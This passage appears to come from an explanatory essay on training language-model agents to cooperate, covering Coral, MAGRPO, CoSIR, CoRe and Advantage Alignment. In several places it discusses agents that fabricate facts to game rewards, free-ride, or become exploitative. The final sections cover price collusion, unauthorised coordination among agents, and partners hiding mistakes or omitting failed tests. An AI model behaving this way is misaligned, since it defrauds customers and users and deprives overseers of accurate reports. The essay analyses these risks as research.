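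Another test used real records from earlier public goods games and either showed or hid them. When another round was likely, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 points for supervised models and by 22 for those with preference or reward training. In the final round, it lowered them by 16 and 12 points, respectively. The differences between the two training stages are small compared with the variation between lineages. The record still mattered in the final round, even though an agent concerned only with its own points should ignore the past when no later round depends on its move. These models seem to have been reacting to how others had treated them or continuing the pattern in the record.

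This test left out the base models, so it can't show whether supervised tuning made agents react more strongly to the same record. The test with invented records included them, but its published averages combine all the patterns and lengths. The researchers have already collected the answers, so they could find out by separating those results by record length.

One-off choices are a poor substitute for either kind of test. In single rounds of the public goods game, models with preference or reward training contributed 9 points more often than supervised models, but over 200 rounds with 40 visible they contributed about 1 point less. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, the later checkpoint compared less favorably with the earlier one in repeated play than in single rounds, in all seven lineages. A developer who tested only single decisions would have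 picked the later checkpoint as the more cooperative one in both games.

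## Training with partners instead of alone

Reinforcement learning on mathematics made DeepSeekMath less generous in the public goods game and hardly changed how Nemotron-Cascade played. In both cases a checker marked the model's answers, and no other agent affected the reward. A developer who wants agents that work well together could train them together instead.

A partner can help to produce the training examples, or its behaviour can affect the reward. In solo training, the reward for an attempt $y_A$ at a question $x$ depends on nothing else. With a partner, it also depends on the partner's output $y_B$:

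$$r(x, y_A) \quad \text{becomes} \quad r(x, y_A, y_B)$$

The same message from A can now earn different rewards depending on what B does with it, which isn't always an advantage. Suppose writing a question in the split-map task takes 1 point from A's score and a useful answer adds 3. Asking then raises A's score on average only if B answers more than one question in three. If B answers one in ten, A loses an average of 0.7 points per question, and reinforcement learning will teach it to stop asking. If B answers half, A gains an average of 0.5 points per question and learns to ask more. When both agents learn at the same time, they could settle into asking and answering or into silence, depending on how they behave at the start.

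### Practising on conversations with a copy

Meta's Coral method includes the partner in the training examples. In *Collaborative Reasoner*, Ni, Desai and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents discuss problems in coding, mathematics, science and social reasoning until they agreed on an answer. Both agents see the whole problem, unlike in a split-map task. The hard part is objecting when the partner is wrong, persuading it, and then committing to a shared answer. Existing models were bad at this. They sometimes failed as a pair on problems they could solve alone, which Ni and colleagues attributed to undesirable social behaviour.

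One model plays both agents to make the training data. *Matrix* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software for running such conversations in bulk, with one copy of the model acting as a teacher and the other as a student. The software extracts their answers as they talk and ends the conversation when the answers match or the agents reach a limit on rounds. On 248 processors, it produced a million conversations between copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a little over four hours. Only 48% of them ended with the two agents agreeing on the right answer, so a model trained to imitate all of them would learn from many failed collaborations.

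For training, Ni and colleagues picked out the turns that helped an agent convince its partner of a correct solution. They used these turns both as examples to imitate and to build pairs of better and worse replies. According to *Meta AI Introduces Collaborative Reasoner (Coral)* (2025), a news summary of the first release, the pipeline samples conversations as a branching tree, filters the branches by what the agents believe, and trains on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The standard DPO loss for one pair is

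$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

$x$ is the conversation so far, $y^{+}$ is the better reply, $y^{-}$ is the worse one, and "ref" marks the model as it was before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when training raises the better reply's probability by a larger factor than the worse reply's. If the partner has just proposed the northern bridge, $y^{+}$ might be an objection that mentions the building site, and $y^{-}$ a polite agreement. The model learns from both replies, whereas in plain imitation it would see only the objection.

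In this kind of training, the partner influences the model only by affecting which pairs are chosen. Once the developers have recorded the conversations, no partner reacts to anything new the model writes.

### What the 16.7 points compare

The Coral paper has one of the few baselines relevant to solo reasoning training. Ni and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning the same Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen 2.5 base models on chains of thought. They report that Coral consistently did better, by up to 16.7 percentage points.

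In an earlier release of the same work, from April 2025, Ni and colleagues reported much larger improvements, of up to 29.4%. The difference is most likely due to the baseline, which was the chain-of-thought score of an equivalent single agent in April and the score of a fine-tuned one in the later version. A stronger baseline leaves less room for improvement. The later version also adds a sixth task, in coding. The 12.7-point gap between the two figures does not measure the value of chain-of-thought fine-tuning, because both are maxima and may come from different models or tasks.

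Meta's *Advancing AI systems through progress in perception, localization, and reasoning* (2025) lists the five original tasks: mathematics problems (MATH), science and general questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), and questions about what characters in a story know and believe (ExploreToM and HiToM). The gains were uneven. According to the news summary, the trained 70-billion-weight Llama model overtook GPT-4o and o1 on MMLU-Pro and ExploreToM, and training also helped on GPQA and HiToM, which it did not include. On MATH, however, the Coral models still trailed models trained on chains of thought. The summary also reports a 47.8% improvement on ExploreToM for the smaller Llama model. Meta's own maximum was 29.4%, so the higher figure is probably a relative gain or a mistake.

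A deficit on MATH would make sense, because a long calculation needs many correct steps in a row and a partner with the same weights will tend to make a mistake at the same step. With a story about who saw what, a second reading is more likely to catch something the first one missed. The later claim of a consistent advantage suggests that the deficit may have disappeared by the final version.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The chain-of-thought score appears to come from a model working alone, while the Coral score comes from a pair of models in conversation. A pair writes more and looks at the problem twice, so it might do better even without special training. A better test would put two copies of the chain-of-thought model into the same conversation, and also let a single copy spend as many tokens as a pair uses on several attempts. If the chain-of-thought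 pair scored well below the Coral pair, that would be strong evidence that practice with a partner teaches something that solo reasoning doesn't.

Ni and colleagues also had people assess the conversations, and they found that the models disagreed more effectively and sounded more natural after training. This fits the way the data were chosen. But an agent also has to give way when its partner is right, and an agent that has learned to persuade will sometimes persuade its partner of an error.

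### One reward for the whole team

Reinforcement learning can reward agents for what they achieve together. Amato and co-authors (2025) introduced MAGRPO, which extends GRPO's group comparison to several agents in a multi-turn conversation. Other fine-tuning methods give each agent its own reward, so a developer has to design a reward for each role that encourages teamwork. MAGRPO treats the task as a cooperative problem in which the agents work towards a common return.

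A common reward is simple, but it doesn't separate the agents' contributions. Suppose two agents play a split map four times and succeed once. The GRPO formula gives the successful attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failed attempt −0.58. If both agents receive the same advantage and B only said "Sounds good!" in the successful game, training reinforces that reply along with A's careful questions. In the failed games, A's good questions get the same −0.58 as whatever went wrong. These errors average out over enough games, but language-model games take a lot of compute.

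Training with partners can produce an agent that leaves the work to others. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues analyse why this laziness arises naturally when language models reason as a team. To counter it, they estimate how much an agent's contribution causally influences what follows. They also found that with closer collaboration, an agent can get lost in a long exchange and stay trapped by earlier, faulty replies. So they added a reward for deliberation that lets the reasoning agent discard noisy output and restart its reasoning.

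A team goal can also teach skills that are difficult to reward when a model trains alone. *Learning what you know from collaborative self-play*, a 2025 paper, uses group tasks to teach models when to use a tool and how to express uncertainty. Developers usually teach such skills one at a time, from curated examples. Working in a team gives models a reason to learn them together, because "I'm fairly sure the bridge is open" helps a partner only if the speaker is usually right when it says so.

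### Paying for each piece of information

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, try to solve the credit problem by scoring each message separately. Their method, CoSIR, uses a toy task where the value of a fact can be computed. Two to four agents must choose among four options. A hidden table rates each option −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the option with the highest total is correct. Each agent sees only part of the table.

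In some of the tables, the ratings that every agent can see favour a wrong option, so agents that discuss only those ratings will quickly agree on a wrong answer. They reach the right option only if they pool their information. If they leave out any rating that only one agent holds, the right option no longer has a clear lead.

Let $K_i$ be everything agent *i* has seen or heard. The evaluator considers all possible tables with a unique best option, treats them as equally likely, and counts the ones that fit:

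$$P(y \mid K_i) = \frac{\text{tables that fit } K_i \text{ in which } y \text{ is best}}{\text{tables that fit } K_i}$$

The team's surprisal adds up how unexpected the correct option $y^*$ would be to each agent:

$$\Phi(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

A message is worth the amount by which it lowers Φ when the other agents receive it. The unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability of the correct option in one listener's view. (Probabilities below 0.0001 count as 0.0001, so that the logarithm always exists.)

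Suppose there are two bridges, each with one rating of +1, 0 or −1. Excluding the three ties leaves six of the nine possible tables. The northern bridge is best in three of them, so an agent that knows neither rating gives it a probability of 1/2, or one bit of surprisal. If A tells B that the northern bridge's rating is +1, the southern bridge must be at 0 or −1, and the northern bridge is best either way. B's surprisal drops to zero, so A's message is worth one bit. If the northern bridge's rating were 0, the southern bridge could be at +1 or −1 and B would still be at 1/2. A's message reporting that rating would be just as true and polite, but worth nothing on its own.

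With four options and five attributes, there are about 3.5 billion tables before removing ties, but Chen and colleagues can still compute the probabilities exactly.

An agent could cheat by inventing a rating that happens to point to the right option. CoSIR therefore rewards only statements that are correct and that the speaker could support from its own briefing or a partner's report, and it penalises invented ones. It doesn't penalise honest statements for misleading temporarily, as can happen when an agent starts with the best option's only poor rating. Every statement also reduces the reward slightly, to discourage repetition.

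Questions need a different reward because a question adds no information by itself. The evaluator looks up the true answer, works out how much it would lower the surprisal of everyone except the agent that holds it, and rewards the question on that basis, whether or not the partner replies. In the earlier example, A stopped asking because B rarely answered. Under this reward, A would still earn a reward for asking B a good question, so B's failure to answer need not train A to stop asking.

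CoSIR also asks each agent privately which option it would choose and what each option's ratings add up to. The reward for these answers is

$$P(\text{chosen option is best} \mid K_i) + \frac{\text{number of correct totals}}{\text{number of options}}$$

A total counts as correct if it follows from the ratings the agent has. An agent that picks an option with a 60% chance of being best and gets three of four totals right earns 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35. It gets credit for a choice that is sensible given the evidence, even if another option turns out to be better.

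During training, copies of the current model play all the roles. At each turn, the model writes several candidate messages from the same point in the conversation. CoSIR scores them all, and one chosen at random continues the game. CoSIR assigns the score for each fact or question to the words that express it. Because the models rarely asked useful questions early on, Chen and colleagues added a few demonstrations.

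### Does the rating game transfer?

They trained three models this way and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models in the same rating game but rewarded only the team's final result, as in MAGRPO. The table shows the average score across the seven tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | Final result rewarded | Information rewarded |
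|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Practising with a partner helped the two smaller models fairly little when only the final result was rewarded. With rewards for information, the average score rose by 3.5 to 4.5 points, and all three models improved on all seven tasks. These gains are modest, but the models had practised only on tables of ratings, and the tests included questions about documents and group mathematics.

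Qwen3-8B improved most, from 64.2 to 75.0, on a test where each agent holds private facts that bear on a common decision. That test is also the most like the training game. On the tasks that Sun and colleagues designed to measure the collaboration gap, its team score rose only from 35.5 to 38.8, and the standard deviation across four runs was larger than the gain. The logic puzzles from Peng and colleagues remained almost impossible, with no trained model scoring above 8%.

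Two methods that add reasoning or revision at test time did not reliably help. Prompting agents to think about their teammates' beliefs raised Qwen3-8B's average by 0.2 points but lowered the averages of the two smaller models by 2.0 and 2.8 points. A structured workflow with rounds of revision raised Qwen3-8B's average by 1.7 points and lowered the other two. This is weak evidence against the mildest version of the claim, that room to reason improves cooperation, at least for small models and these prompts.

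The conversations changed in roughly the intended ways. On the test with private facts, Qwen3-8B's agents disclosed 74% of them, up from 69%, and did so earlier. A classification of failures, pooled over three tasks and all three models, covers some of the stages at which Sun and colleagues saw conversations break down:

| Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without asking for clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
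| Ignoring a partner's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Checking the answer incompletely or not at all | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Checking it wrongly | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| Withholding information | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Stopping too early | 6.8% | 8.8% |

The agents asked, listened and checked somewhat more often, but they didn't get better at checking. Oddly, disclosure rose while withholding stayed the same. Perhaps the agents shared more of the facts they would have mentioned eventually, or the two measures capture different things. About half of the conversations still lacked a proper check. The four instructions that Sun and colleagues added to the prompt produced gains of a similar size without any training, though the two studies used different models. The obvious next step is to give trained agents the prompt as well.

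Unlike Coral, CoSIR has no comparison group trained to reason alone. The two Qwen3 models had already had a lot of this training, while Gemma 3 4B was an instruction-tuned release, and all three improved by about the same amount. This suggests Qwen3's earlier reasoning training hadn't taught what the rating game teaches. But a proper control would give one agent the whole table, reward it for correct choices and totals, and train it for the same length of time. This control is needed because part of CoSIR's reward is for arithmetic, and correct totals help in any task with numbers. The evidence for a real gain in teamwork is that the trained models stayed within a point of their starting scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following.

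### Partners with different habits

Coral and CoSIR both train a model with copies of itself. Copies may learn private habits that work only among themselves, as happened with the models that each gave the lamp a fixed meaning. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for having a partner.

*CoRe* (2026) trains two models on each other's successes to reduce the mistakes they share. It rewards correct answers, reasoning that overlaps little with the partner's, and solving problems the partner gets wrong. On a standard set of school arithmetic problems, at least one of two answers was right 99.54% of the time, compared with 82.50% when a single model was trained to reason alone.

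*CoRe* rewards models for being different, and its score gives full credit if either answer is right, so it doesn't measure cooperation in the usual sense. Two models that each solve 80% of the problems will have at least one right answer 96% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they always fail on the same problems. A real team also has to recognise which answer to use, and Coral trains this skill. The two methods might work well together, since agents that disagree for good reasons give each other something to discuss.

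Differences in ability also matter. Tandem Reinforcement Learning, published in June 2026, puts a weaker partner inside the reasoning run. If the reward depends on what the weaker partner achieves, it encourages the stronger model to write in a way that others can follow, which solo rewards don't do. The natural baseline is the same run without the partner. The stronger model could also learn to suit only the partner it trained with, so the natural test is to pair it with one from a different model family.

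Compositional RL, a method from October 2026, comes with evidence that a model's solo strength is only weakly linked to its usefulness to a team. If so, developers can't rely on ordinary benchmarks alone to train and select team members. However, the link will look weak in any group of models that are about equally strong alone. Stronger models lost less when they worked in pairs on the two-agent puzzles from Sun and colleagues, which seems to suggest a closer link, but a model can keep its own score in a team without adding much to anyone else's. Whatever the strength of the link, a team reward selects directly for usefulness to the team.

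The Playpen project (2025) compared imitation of successful games, DPO and GRPO as ways to train a model on dialogue games, which have fixed rules and are won or lost mainly by talking. It started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Imitation improved the model on new rounds of the games it had practised but damaged other skills. GRPO, in which the model learned from its own games, gave more even improvements without the same damage. The Hanabi training also produced a much larger gain from reinforcement learning than from imitation, though the two methods used different data. Neither project gave another copy of the model the same amount of practice on solo problems for comparison.

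### When the partner's gain is a loss

Using a team reward assumes that the agents share a goal. In a social dilemma, each agent normally learns from its own points, and ordinary reinforcement learning then strongly favours defection. In the four-player public goods game, an agent always earns more by keeping its points than by contributing them, so when GRPO compares several attempts made against the same choices by the other players, keeping gets the positive advantage. In a repeated game, partners could reverse this by retaliating against defection, but agents that are all learning to keep their points have no cooperation to withdraw.

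*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect in practice. The models tended to cooperate at first, but standard reinforcement learning made them opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial models. They trained with a partner throughout, and their reward depended on the partner's moves. Evidently, training with partners doesn't teach cooperation by itself, and the reward also has to give an agent some incentive to take its partner's results into account.

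The remedy is an algorithm called Advantage Alignment, first developed for much smaller networks. It changes the advantage that an action receives in training. In its basic form, with the constants simplified,

$$\tilde{A}_t = A_t + \beta \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k\right) B_t$$

where $A_t$ is how much better than expected the action in round *t* is for the agent, and $B_t$ is the same for its partner. The sum adds up how well earlier rounds went for the agent, with γ giving less weight to older ones, and β sets the strength of the whole term.

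Suppose the agent loses 0.5 by helping, its partner gains 0.8, and β is 1. Ordinary training uses only the −0.5, so it discourages helping. If the past rounds went well and the sum is +1, the new advantage is −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, and training encourages helping. If the partner has been exploiting the agent and the sum is −1, the advantage is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, and training discourages helping even more. The agent should therefore learn to return good treatment and to stop helping a partner that exploits it.

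In the experiments, the resulting agents earned higher joint payoffs than agents with standard training, and greedy agents could not easily exploit them. The experiments included a new game, Trust-and-Split, in which players need to communicate in ordinary language to do well together. These results are better evidence than near-perfect cooperation between copies of the same agent, which was the only evidence from training on forward-looking traces. However, both groups of agents trained with partners, so the comparison shows the effect that changing the reward can have, but not how a model with the same amount of solo reasoning training would have behaved.

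### Whom the agents cooperate with

Most of these methods treat more cooperation as better, but whether it is better depends on the partner. CoSIR's team surprisal is a sum over all the agents in the conversation, so it rewards an agent for telling useful facts to any of them. That is appropriate for teammates in a rating game, but an agent negotiating a salary shouldn't tell the employer's agent the lowest offer its user would accept, even though that fact is extremely informative. A developer could leave the employer's agent out of the sum, or count its surprisal with the opposite sign, but every training task would then have to specify which agents are on the same side.

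Joint payoffs have a similar problem because they count only the players' outcomes. Two pricing agents that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more. Competition law exists largely to prevent this kind of cooperation. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment might be very good at sustaining it, since the agent rewards a partner that also keeps its prices high and stops favouring one that undercuts it.

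Agents that supervise other agents are a harder case, because a developer wants a reviewer to share information with the agent it reviews and understand its reasoning, but not to help it hide a mistake. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had coordinated with each other without authorisation. Agents that were better at sharing information and dividing up work would also be better at unauthorised coordination, whether they learned those skills by reasoning alone or by practising with partners.

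The training tasks could include cases where the agent should refuse its partner, such as when the partner asks for private data, proposes skipping a check the user required, or suggests leaving a failed test out of the report. The reward would then depend on the user's instructions as well as the partner's success. An evaluation could report how often the agent helps when it should and how often it helps in cases where it should refuse, since a method that makes agents agreeable to everyone will raise both rates.
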